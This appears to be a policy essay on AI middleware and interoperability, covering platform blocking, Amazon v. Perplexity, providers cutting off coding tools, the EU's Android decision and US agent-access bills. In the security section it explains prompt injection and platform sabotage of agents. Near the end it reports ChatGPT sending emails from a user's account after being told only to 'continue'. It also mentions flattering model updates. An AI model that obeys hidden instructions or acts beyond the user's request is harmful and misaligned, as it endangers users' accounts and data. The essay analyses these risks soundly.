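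This evidence is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update months before the campaign began, and Wu did not measure flattery. The posts praised qualities a good assistant should have, such as naturalness, empathy and an understanding of context. About 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to people dismissing GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded, or dismissing their posts as spam.

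Model providers also want to please their customers, and the flattering update came from OpenAI itself. If flattery sells, excluding independent layers would not remove the incentive to flatter. Competition would at least allow someone to sell a layer that argues with its user, or one that points out when the assistant has changed its answer to match the user's opinion. Probably few people would buy either, judging by how participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge rated the most effective algorithm.

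Even a loyal agent that never flatters could narrow its user's life. Goodman cites the scholars Bartholomew and Becher, who warn that a shopping agent trained on past purchases may hold people to their old tastes. Part of growing up is deciding that you no longer like what you used to, and an agent that always buys the usual gives you fewer chances to notice that your tastes have changed. Users could ask for variety, but those who most need it may be the least likely to ask.

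Nobody has yet offered a large group of people a real choice of middleware for an AI assistant and recorded what they picked. It is plausible that people would choose middleware that flatters them, but the size of that risk is unknown.

### Is a choice of answers enough?

A choice of middleware layers might offer less than it appears to. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes "outcome pluralism", in which a system can produce a range of answers, from "procedural pluralism", in which the people affected have power over how the system frames the problem, what it counts as evidence and how it changes.

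One of Mushkani's examples is a project to train an image model to design more inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The training method needed a winner for each pair, so the project combined people's judgements on all six criteria by majority vote. People preferred the new model's images to the old one's, but they often rated a pair as neutral. They may have been torn between two criteria or disagreed about what "safety" meant, and the training method could not use that information.

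The same could happen with the minimum wage. One layer might produce answers that favor a rise and another answers that oppose it, but both might treat the question as a trade-off between pay and jobs because the underlying model does. A person who thinks the question is really about the dignity of work could try every layer without finding an answer that takes that view seriously.

Middleware can partly meet this objection. A trade union that writes its own instructions can tell the model to start from dignity, which gives the union more power over the framing than a company's feedback form would. But the union still has no say over the training data or the provider's later changes to the model.

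*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an index that scores AI companies on whether the people they affect can shape their goals, data and safeguards. The index gives no credit for general feedback channels that don't record what the company did in response. By that standard, many Keep4o supporters were asking for procedural pluralism. They posted more often to demand that OpenAI explain its decisions and take responsibility for them (12,748 posts) than to ask for access to the model (11,613). Letting them choose among middleware layers would not have met either demand.

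Middleware might have given individual users some bargaining power, though. Wu notes that large organisations can use contracts and technical resources to protect themselves when a provider changes a model, and that individuals usually can't. An independent service with a million subscribers could negotiate for longer notice of changes on their behalf, and could threaten to move them all to a competitor. Users would then have some influence over the provider's decisions as well as a choice of answers, but only if the provider let the service connect to its models.

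## Can a platform or model provider shut an independent layer out?

A platform can usually keep an independent layer out, sometimes just by raising a price. Block Party lost its main feature when Twitter made its API more expensive. Reddit never banned Apollo, an independent app for reading the site, but Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, closed it after Reddit set a price of $12,000 per 50 million requests in 2023. He calculated that the app's 7 billion requests a month would cost about $20 million a year.

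Software that works without an API, such as a browser extension, can still violate the terms of service, the contract people accept when they open an account. Facebook's terms, for example, forbid collecting its data by automated means without permission. A platform can close the accounts of both the users and the developer of a forbidden tool.

Platforms also block software directly. A browser sends a short label, called a user-agent string, with each request, and a site can refuse requests whose label identifies an AI agent. In August 2025 Amazon updated its robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, to restrict software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Software can get around both measures by ignoring the file and sending a false label. The platform can then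 go to court, though a threatening letter is often enough to make small developers stop, because few can afford a legal defence.

### Why a platform would bother

Lin and colleagues argue that "superplatforms" will have to resist AI agents. These are companies that serve as the main gateway to other people's goods or information, as Google does for search and Amazon does for shopping. A gateway makes money from advertising. It controls what people see, so it can sell the best positions to advertisers, and it records what people do there, which makes the ads more effective. Google's advertising brought in $264 billion in 2024.

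An agent threatens both sources of income. If it reads the search results and reports the answer, the user never looks at the sponsored links. The agent's maker also learns what the user wanted and what they did about it. Advertisers might eventually pay the agent's maker instead, and users would then have swapped one gatekeeper for another. We therefore can't judge whether an agent is loyal to its user from a platform's reasons for resisting it.

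Lin and colleagues consider how a platform might respond to independent agents. It could build its own agent, but Amazon's agent only shops at Amazon, and people will want one that can also book a flight. It could charge for its API, but that wouldn't affect agents that read the screen. The remaining option is sabotage, where the platform adds page elements that a person would hardly notice but that send an agent clicking in circles or steer it towards a sponsored product. Lin and colleagues forecast sabotage but do not recommend it.

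The argument is theoretical, has no formal model, and assumes that the platform makes its money from human attention, that agents ignore advertisements, and that platforms struggle to detect agents that behave like people. Amazon fits the first assumption only partly. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, but that was about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), and it still makes a sale when an agent buys a kettle. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that Amazon was talking to possible agent partners. The third assumption also looks doubtful, since Amazon has detected and blocked at least two agents that did not identify themselves. "Compelled" is therefore too strong for Amazon, though it may suit a company that earns almost all its revenue from advertising, such as Meta.

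### Access without permission in US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1984 to protect government and financial computers and later extended it to almost any computer on the internet. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" and obtaining information from it. Breaking it is a crime, and a company that loses at least $5,000 in a year as a result can also sue.

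An independent layer often has a user's permission to access their account but not the platform's. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, courts had to decide whose permission counts. Power ran an early service similar to middleware, a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In 2008 it offered users a reward for inviting their friends, and it caused Facebook to send those friends messages. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

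In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, and that Power could at first reasonably have thought its users' permission was enough. Once the letter arrived, Power needed Facebook's permission as well. The judges compared Power to someone who has a friend's permission to fetch jewellery from the friend's safe deposit box, but who arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person in despite the friend's permission.

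This rule is bad for middleware because it lets a platform override a user's consent by sending a letter. The rule matters less for pages that anyone can read without logging in. In 2022 the same court found that hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, probably did not need LinkedIn's authorisation under the CFAA. Later that year a trial judge still found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

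### The unfollowing tool

Ethan Zuckerman, whose lab built Gobo, tried to settle the question before a platform could sue. The idea for Zuckerman's planned tool came from Louis Barclay, a British developer whose browser extension, Unfollow Everything, automatically unfollowed all of a Facebook user's friends, groups and pages. This emptied the feed but kept the friendships. In 2021 Facebook sent Barclay a letter demanding an end to the extension and permanently disabled Barclay's accounts. Barclay withdrew it.

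Zuckerman planned a new version, which would also let users volunteer for a study of how being without the feed affected them. In May 2024, with lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute, he asked a federal court in California to declare that Meta could not lawfully stop it.

The most original part of the case relied on Section 230, the 1996 law best known for protecting platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Section 230(c)(2)(B) also protects anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict access to certain material, including anything obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Zuckerman's lawyers argued that a user who wants an empty feed finds the feed objectionable, and that the extension is a means of restricting access to it.

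The theory is plausible. Congress wanted to encourage filters that people could run for themselves, and in 2009 the Ninth Circuit held that the clause protected the security company Kaspersky from a suit by a firm whose software it had blocked. In 2019 the court held that the clause does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. That limit should not affect a professor who wants people to see less of Facebook, but it might affect a rival social network that offered the same tool.

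Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on the theory, leaving Zuckerman free to sue again. He had not finished the tool, and Corley thought that whether Section 230 protected it would depend on details that might still change. It is reasonable for a court to avoid hypothetical questions, but this means developers can't find out whether Meta could win a lawsuit against them until they build the tool and risk being sued.

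A victory would also have had limits. The clause covers tools that restrict access, so it would apply much better to Block Party or a filter for hostile posts than to a feed like For You, which recommends posts. It also protects a developer only from legal liability, so Facebook could still redesign its pages to break the extension or close the accounts of people who use it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

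Perplexity, the AI search service, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Comet runs on the user's computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

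Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of the site, so even an agent that followed the rules could not log in to a customer's account. Comet did not identify its agent, and Amazon's complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, alleges that Comet passed itself off as Chrome. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint also alleges that Amazon blocked Comet on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade the block within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label that Comet sends.

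It is reasonable for Amazon to want to know which visitors are machines, but a label identifying an agent would also let Amazon block it. An agent that Amazon does not want therefore has to choose between identifying itself and getting access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling.

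Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She relied on *Power Ventures*, which no court had previously applied to an AI agent, and found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. According to Search Engine Journal, the order barred Perplexity from using any AI agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

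The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026. Chesney had asked whether Perplexity had Amazon's authorisation. Smith, writing for the three-judge panel, first asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, which the statute also requires.

The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, meaning a person or a company, and Smith held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, however advanced it may be. So the court had to decide whether Perplexity had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send instructions back to it, but they never communicate with Amazon's servers. Smith concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Amazon's claim under California's similar law failed for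 the same reason.

Two other considerations also supported Perplexity's position. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. And if Perplexity were violating the CFAA by accessing Amazon, ordinary shoppers who used Perplexity might be guilty of helping it commit a crime.

The court also doubted that Comet had done Amazon much harm. Amazon had argued that its reputation could suffer because the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method for a customer, but Smith found this harm rather abstract, since the customer had chosen to use the Assistant. Amazon's security evidence was also limited, because only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

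McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had already called Chesney's decision a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. The appeal judges' treatment of *Power Ventures* is also somewhat awkward. Smith correctly pointed out that the 2016 judges had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on permission. But this means that a great deal now depends on where the software runs. If an agent did the same errand for the same customer from a company's server, the company would have a weaker defence because its own computer would be visiting Amazon.

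Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, so the ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Chesney after deciding only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. Smith stressed that the court was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. Smith also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and whether, on different facts, it might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself.

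The court also did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighs a customer's consent, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* still governs that question when a company accesses a platform's computers, so a platform can still use it against middleware that logs in to people's accounts from its own servers.

Smith added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has since done so. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can make purchases for its users. Amazon asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse, and Meta declined. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. People who used Muse to shop there saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions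 "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta says Muse keeps the passwords in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Even so, the risk is worth taking seriously, because an agent that can log in to millions of shopping accounts is a tempting target for attackers.

An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison fits an app that lists the restaurant and takes a cut, but it fits less well when an agent acts more like a friend who picks up your dinner. It would seem odd for a restaurant to turn that friend away. Amazon has itself been testing Buy For Me, which buys products from other shops' websites, so it has an interest on both sides of the argument.

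Muse also differs from Comet in where it runs, which may matter in court. TechSpot reports that Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, so its visits to Amazon probably come from Meta's computers and not the customer's. In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) interprets the August ruling as protecting agents that run on the shopper's own machine. If that interpretation is right, Amazon might still have a hacking claim against Meta, although it has so far relied on its contract with customers.

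Amazon's new complaint against Perplexity, filed on 21 September, also relies on contract law. Constantin reports that it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. If the accusation concerns how Comet's servers work, and Amazon can prove it, the question of who accessed what may return, because Smith left open how different facts would be decided.

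Platforms can also use contract law against outside agents. Amazon's terms bind its customers, so it could close the account of anyone who shops through one. Suing customers would make little sense, but the risk of losing an account with years of orders and a paid membership would put most people off using a shopping assistant. Amazon might also sue the agent's maker for encouraging customers to break their contracts, though the Ninth Circuit has not decided whether such a claim would succeed.

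The ruling still helps developers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes it as potentially offering some protection, and the threat of a federal hacking claim is much more frightening to a small company than a dispute about terms of service. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The ruling should also help with part of Zuckerman's problem, because an extension that unfollows people from inside the user's own browser looks much like Comet.

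A browser extension that only rearranges a page has an even stronger position. Smith discussed an earlier case in which Meta sued BrandTotal, whose extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to its users. The trial judge declined to treat this as access to Meta's computers. The Ninth Circuit thought the Assistant did more than BrandTotal's extension and still ruled for Perplexity, so software that hides or reorders posts on the user's device should face little risk under the CFAA.

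### When the model provider cuts off a tool

Model providers can also restrict access to their models, as Anthropic did in June 2025 when it cut most of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf, a company that made a coding assistant, had been using. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. News reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Windsurf bought some capacity elsewhere and let users connect with their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI never bought Windsurf.

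Most of the later disputes concerned subscriptions. Anthropic sells Claude through its API, which charges by use, and through subscriptions, which cost a fixed amount a month and include Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A heavy user can get far more usage from a subscription than the same money would buy through the API. Outside tools such as OpenCode, an open-source rival to Claude Code, let people sign in with their subscriptions, partly by identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

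In January 2026 Anthropic blocked this use of outside tools. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the practice broke the company's terms. He added that the tools produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, which made it hard to help users who hit limits or lost their accounts. Developers objected that they had paid for the use and should be able to choose the software. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the decision "very customer hostile".

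A month later, Google similarly cut off people who had connected OpenClaw, the open-source agent, to its coding product Antigravity. Some paying subscribers complained that they had received no warning. Varun Mohan, a Google executive who had come from Windsurf, defended the decision, saying that a surge of malicious use had badly degraded the service for everyone else. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called the response draconian.

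In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting its subscriptions cover OpenClaw and similar tools. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that the company had not designed subscriptions for the way these tools use its models and had to manage its limited capacity. People could still use OpenClaw with Claude if they paid by usage. Steinberger, who had by then joined OpenAI, complained that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own closed product and then locked out open source.

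The cost argument is believable. A company can offer a fixed price only if most people use much less than the maximum, and an agent that works all night breaks that assumption. Anthropic also left the API open to the same tools, which it probably would not have done if it had simply wanted to get rid of them. But its own tool, Claude Code, kept the cheaper price, so users had to pay more for an independent rival, however good it was. Competition lawyers have long been interested in that sort of arrangement.

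The providers' other reasons vary in strength. Abuse is a real problem, but cutting off everyone who uses a popular tool punishes many people who did nothing malicious. Outside tools could presumably send the diagnostic data too, if the provider told developers what to include. Windsurf's case is the most worrying for middleware, because its access shrank over who might own it rather than anything its software did. A children's charity that built a safer chatbot on Claude would probably not alarm Anthropic, but a company that let millions of people switch easily between Claude and its competitors might.

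These examples nearly all involve coding tools, and the people affected were mostly programmers who could switch within an afternoon. They show what providers can do to an outside tool, but not how often they would do it to a layer that changed political answers or protected privacy.

### Why the Amazon ruling does not open up a model

*Amazon v. Perplexity* would not have helped most of these developers, because the customer in that case had an Amazon account and the visits to the site came from the customer's own computer. A middleware company that reaches a model through the API usually has its own account and sends the questions from its own servers, so it is the one accessing the provider's computers. It has also signed a contract that sets out what it may do.

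OpenCode was closer to Comet, since it ran on the user's machine and used the user's own subscription. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Anthropic might well have struggled to win a hacking claim against OpenCode's developers. But it blocked OpenCode without one, by changing its servers to reject the requests. Nothing in the ruling forbids that, since the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity but did not order Amazon to let Comet in.

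A model provider can also block outside tools more easily than an online store can. Amazon has to keep its pages open to hundreds of millions of people using ordinary browsers, and an agent's traffic can pass for theirs. A provider's API serves only customers with a key, which the provider can cancel. Because each request uses the provider's expensive computing power, the provider has a better reason than Amazon to limit what outside tools can do, and a court would probably be more sympathetic to the provider.

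The ruling is most useful to a layer that runs in the user's browser on the ordinary ChatGPT or Claude website. Such a layer acts after the user has received the answer. The provider could still forbid such layers in its terms of service.

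## Can the law require companies to open up?

A platform that can shut out independent layers, or price them out of business, has little reason to support one that threatens its income. An interoperability mandate is a law that requires a company to let outsiders connect to its product. Fukuyama's group wanted one for social media, and Keller's magic APIs would have needed one too. The European Union now has such a law, and in July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces it, ordered Google to open Android phones to AI assistants that compete with Gemini.

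### How a mandate works

A mandate has to specify which companies it binds, what they must open, who gets access and on what terms. A gap in any of these can make the rest useless. Reddit never closed its API to the third-party app Apollo, for instance, so a duty to offer an API would have changed nothing without a rule about the price. A company can also undermine access by redesigning the interface every few weeks or keeping a faster one for its own products.

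The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", large platform companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. Broadly, a company qualifies if it is worth at least €75 billion or has annual EU sales of €7.5 billion, and if its service has had 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years. In 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

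One part of the Act covers horizontal interoperability, a connection between rival services, and requires Meta to let other messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp users. Middleware needs vertical interoperability, which lets outside firms build on top of a platform. Article 6(7) requires this for operating systems and virtual assistants. The gatekeeper must give outside firms free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use, and can limit that access only as strictly necessary to protect the system's integrity.

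Equal access is a clever standard because the Commission only has to compare what Gemini gets with what a rival gets, not decide what a phone ought to do. But a company can also comply by removing the feature for everyone. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) argues that Google's easiest way to comply would be to withdraw Gemini's special features from the EU, and says that Apple is leaving its new Siri AI out of iOS 27 there. Google may not do this, because withdrawal would hurt it badly while it is competing with ChatGPT. If it did, Europeans would lose those features and gain nothing.

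### The Android decision

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. On these phones, Gemini can wake when the user calls it, read the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, while other assistants have had little or no access to these functions. The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted its decision on 16 July.

The decision is binding, but it carries no fines. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that this type of proceeding specifies what a gatekeeper must do, without judging whether it has broken the law. If Google ignored the measures, the Commission could open a separate case, which can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

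The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a page of questions and answers, describes the 11 features that Google must open:

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do with it | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Always-on wake word | Start when the user says its name, even with the display off | No |
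| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Google's on-device models | Call the small models already on the phone, including Gemini Nano | No |
| Its own on-device models | Install and run them on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |
| Central access to app data | Search the data that apps store on the phone, all in one place | Yes |
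| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions without a request, such as showing a flight number when a partner asks for it | Yes |
| Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps by imitating the user, in a separate window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |

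The user has to consent before an assistant can use any of these features. Google must provide them on every manufacturer's Android phones and can't reserve them for the user's default assistant. When Google's own services get a new function in one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time.

The six features that don't require certification will be open to any app, not only AI assistants. According to Bologa's *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (2026), Google asked to restrict these too. The Commission refused, reasoning that rivals need only the access Google's own services have, but Google can ask again.

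For the other five, Google can require an app to prove that it meets certain privacy, security and integrity standards. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start taking applications. Google or an independent certifier then has four weeks to decide on each application. Google can't add commercial conditions.

Google's own services must meet the same conditions, so Gemini will have to pass whatever test Google sets. That should discourage Google from writing absurd requirements, but it protects less against requirements that suit Gemini, because Google knows in advance what Gemini can do. Users can also waive certification for a particular service on their own phone.

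*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis on Wolters Kluwer's competition blog, argues that the Commission has handed much of the control back to Google. The five restricted features are almost exactly the ones that would make a rival assistant worth having. Google can require an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", both of which are harder to check than whether an API works. Google also approves the independent certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and can suspend an assistant when it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users.

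The Commission was stricter with Apple in March 2025. Its decision on headphones, watches and other devices that connect to iPhones said that a gatekeeper could not decide which outside firms benefit. Wolters Kluwer finds the change hard to square with the Act and thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier. They are riskier, since they can read a user's email and reply to it, which headphones can't do. The complaint about transparency is harder to answer. The draft would have made Google give the Commission public versions of all its progress reports, but the final decision guarantees only one type, so developers will find it harder to see whether Google is on schedule.

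Most of the features must work in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has an extra year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. In September 2026 it appealed to the EU's General Court, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the Android decision would "weaken vital security protections", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise.

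### What stays closed

The decision gives other assistants more access to the phone but doesn't open up the large models. A voter who distrusts Gemini on the minimum wage could ask another assistant by saying its name. A trade union could build an assistant that its members can open with one button. But nobody would gain any power to check, rewrite or add sources to Gemini's answers. The small exception is Gemini Nano, which runs on the phone. Other developers could already use it and will now get it on the same terms as Google's services, but they still can't change how Google trained it.

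OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that already have popular assistants are best placed to use all this. That is still useful competition. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the draft measures "substantive and well-targeted". A second decision on the same day should also help these companies. It requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027, and companies whose chatbots search the web can apply for it.

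Social media middleware could also benefit, though the Commission doesn't mention it. Browser extensions that reorder feeds don't work on phones, which limited the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. An Android app with live access to the screen could in principle read a Facebook feed as the user scrolls and flag posts the user wants to avoid. Like the extensions, it would have access only to what Facebook had sent.

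The DMA could reach further into AI without a new law. Article 6(7) covers virtual assistants as well as operating systems, and ChatGPT might fit the Act's broad definition of a virtual assistant. If the Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to give outside services access to the same features of the assistant that its own services use. A comparison-shopping service could then demand the same place in a conversation as OpenAI's own shopping tools. But outside services could demand only what OpenAI gives its own, so if no OpenAI service can switch off the model's refusals or rewrite its answers, they would have no right to do so either.

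### A right to appoint an agent

American bills instead start from what the user can already do. The *ACCESS Act of 2025*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced with Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers communications platforms that make money from user data and have more than 100 million monthly users in the United States. These platforms would have to let people move their data to a competitor, communicate with people who use competing services, and appoint an outside agent to manage their interactions, content and account settings "on the same terms as a user".

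The agent would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The agent could charge the user a fee, but it could not use the user's data for its own commercial gain or benefit itself at the user's expense. The platform could turn away agents that hadn't registered or that repeatedly helped fraudsters.

Block Party would have fitted this scheme well, because users can block harassers themselves, only more slowly. It is less clear that the bill would have saved it. The section on competing services requires a platform's fees to be proportional to its costs, but the section on agents has no such rule, so Twitter could have argued that its new API prices were lawful.

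Warner has introduced versions of the bill since 2019. The 2025 version went to the Senate Commerce Committee that May, and PolicySoup's *ACCESS Act of 2025* page still listed it there in mid-2026. The bill might not apply to AI assistants. Its definition covers "communications and information services", which could include a chatbot, but a company that funds its chatbot through subscriptions could argue that the bill doesn't apply because it doesn't make money from user data.

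Warner removed that doubt in June 2026 with a discussion draft called the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. The draft explicitly covers AI services along with social media, shopping and personal finance, and it lowers the threshold to 50 million American customers. Sen. Warner's office (2026) published it for comment before formal introduction, so it is further from becoming law than the ACCESS Act.

The draft addresses many of the tactics that platforms have used against outsiders. Fees would have to be proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and an agent's maker could ask the FTC to review them. A platform could set security standards, but it would have to publish them and report each refusal to the FTC. The maker of a rejected agent would have time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, and could then appeal. Changing an interface to undermine agents would be illegal,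 and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Under these rules, Amazon could have kept Perplexity's agent out only by showing that the agent failed a published standard.

Agents would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep records the user could inspect, and never use the user's data for advertising. Terms of service couldn't waive these duties, which are close to the duty of loyalty that Stanford HAI proposed.

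If the draft became law and covered ChatGPT, an outside agent could put the voter's minimum-wage question to ChatGPT, check the answer against other sources and change the voter's settings. But the draft gives agents no greater access than users have, so the system prompt and the provider's refusals would stay out of the agent's reach. The draft would therefore protect middleware that works from outside the assistant, such as a browser extension or a personal agent, without opening the assistant itself.

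The draft might not help developers much when a model provider objects to the cost. Anthropic could still have charged OpenClaw's users by usage, because the draft allows usage limits and extra fees for heavy use. But the terms would have to be nondiscriminatory, so Anthropic would have to justify charging less for its own coding tool.

The FTC would also decide which agents could operate. Fukuyama's group worried that a president could misuse the agency it proposed, and the same worry applies here. An administration that disliked an agent's politics could look for a reason to deregister it.

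The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which passed the state's House by 64 votes to 1 according to Harvard's Ash Center, took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Counsel Stack's *Data interoperability requirements* (2026), it requires social media companies to provide an interface through which users can share a common set of their personal data between the services they choose. The data include the user's social graph, the record of who is connected to whom, so the act addresses the main reason people stay on Facebook. It doesn't give users a choice of ranking on Facebook itself, and it covers only social media services, so ordinary AI assistants fall outside it. The legislature has passed new definitions that will replace the current ones in July 2027.

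Some supporters of agents want a broader right. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, argues that platforms should not be able to discriminate against people because of the tools they use, and notes that some state bills provide a right of access more directly than the ACCESS Act does. Boulos gives the example of Salesforce, which changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, an AI search tool, from using data from Slack, its workplace messaging service. A right limited to services with 50 or 100 million American customers might not cover many cases like that. A right that applied to every service would also bind small shops and forums that can't afford to build and maintain an interface. Boulos has a stake in the answer as head of policy at Imbue, a company that builds agents.

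### Would openness make phones less safe?

Google's main objection to the Android decision is that criminals will use it. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, object most strongly to two parts. First, any app will be able to ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without being vetted. Second, users can waive certification, so a scammer on the phone could talk a victim into letting a malicious app operate every other app. Kleidermacher and Liderman call such loopholes "a gift to scammers". Twelve outside security specialists signed the post.

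They also point out that an honest assistant can do harm. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in an email or web page, and the assistant follows them as though they came from its user. An assistant that can open the user's banking app might then do much more harm than one that can only chat.

The danger is real, but the post doesn't show how much the decision adds to it. The $442 billion it cites in worldwide scam losses in a single year occurred without the new measures. Google also complains that independent certifiers could admit apps without Google's oversight, but Wolters Kluwer reads the measures as letting Google approve the certifiers and revoke certificates. The Commission says access to the microphone and screen will be subject to the same consent and awareness conditions that apply to Google.

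George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, argues that incumbents have a commercial interest in making openness look dangerous. Apple has the same interest as Google because Article 6(7) binds it too. Apple (2026) told the Commission in May that the draft measures "would create unjustifiable privacy and security risks". Several of the specialists who signed Google's post work for product testing and certification firms, which might gain from a stricter certification scheme.

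The incumbent's motives don't show whether its security claims are true, though. Bologa, who cites Colville, wants regulators to test those claims in a way that could confirm or refute them. For example, an assistant that asks to manage a calendar should be tested on how it handles a malicious invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a user who has just withdrawn permission. Independent certifiers and the Commission would see the detailed results, and Google's assistant would undergo the same tests.

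That seems the best answer available. It would also tell users whether an assistant can do a task safely, while a consent screen shows only what the assistant is trying to do. The kind of incident Bologa worries about has already happened. A researcher reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from the researcher's account after being told only to "continue".

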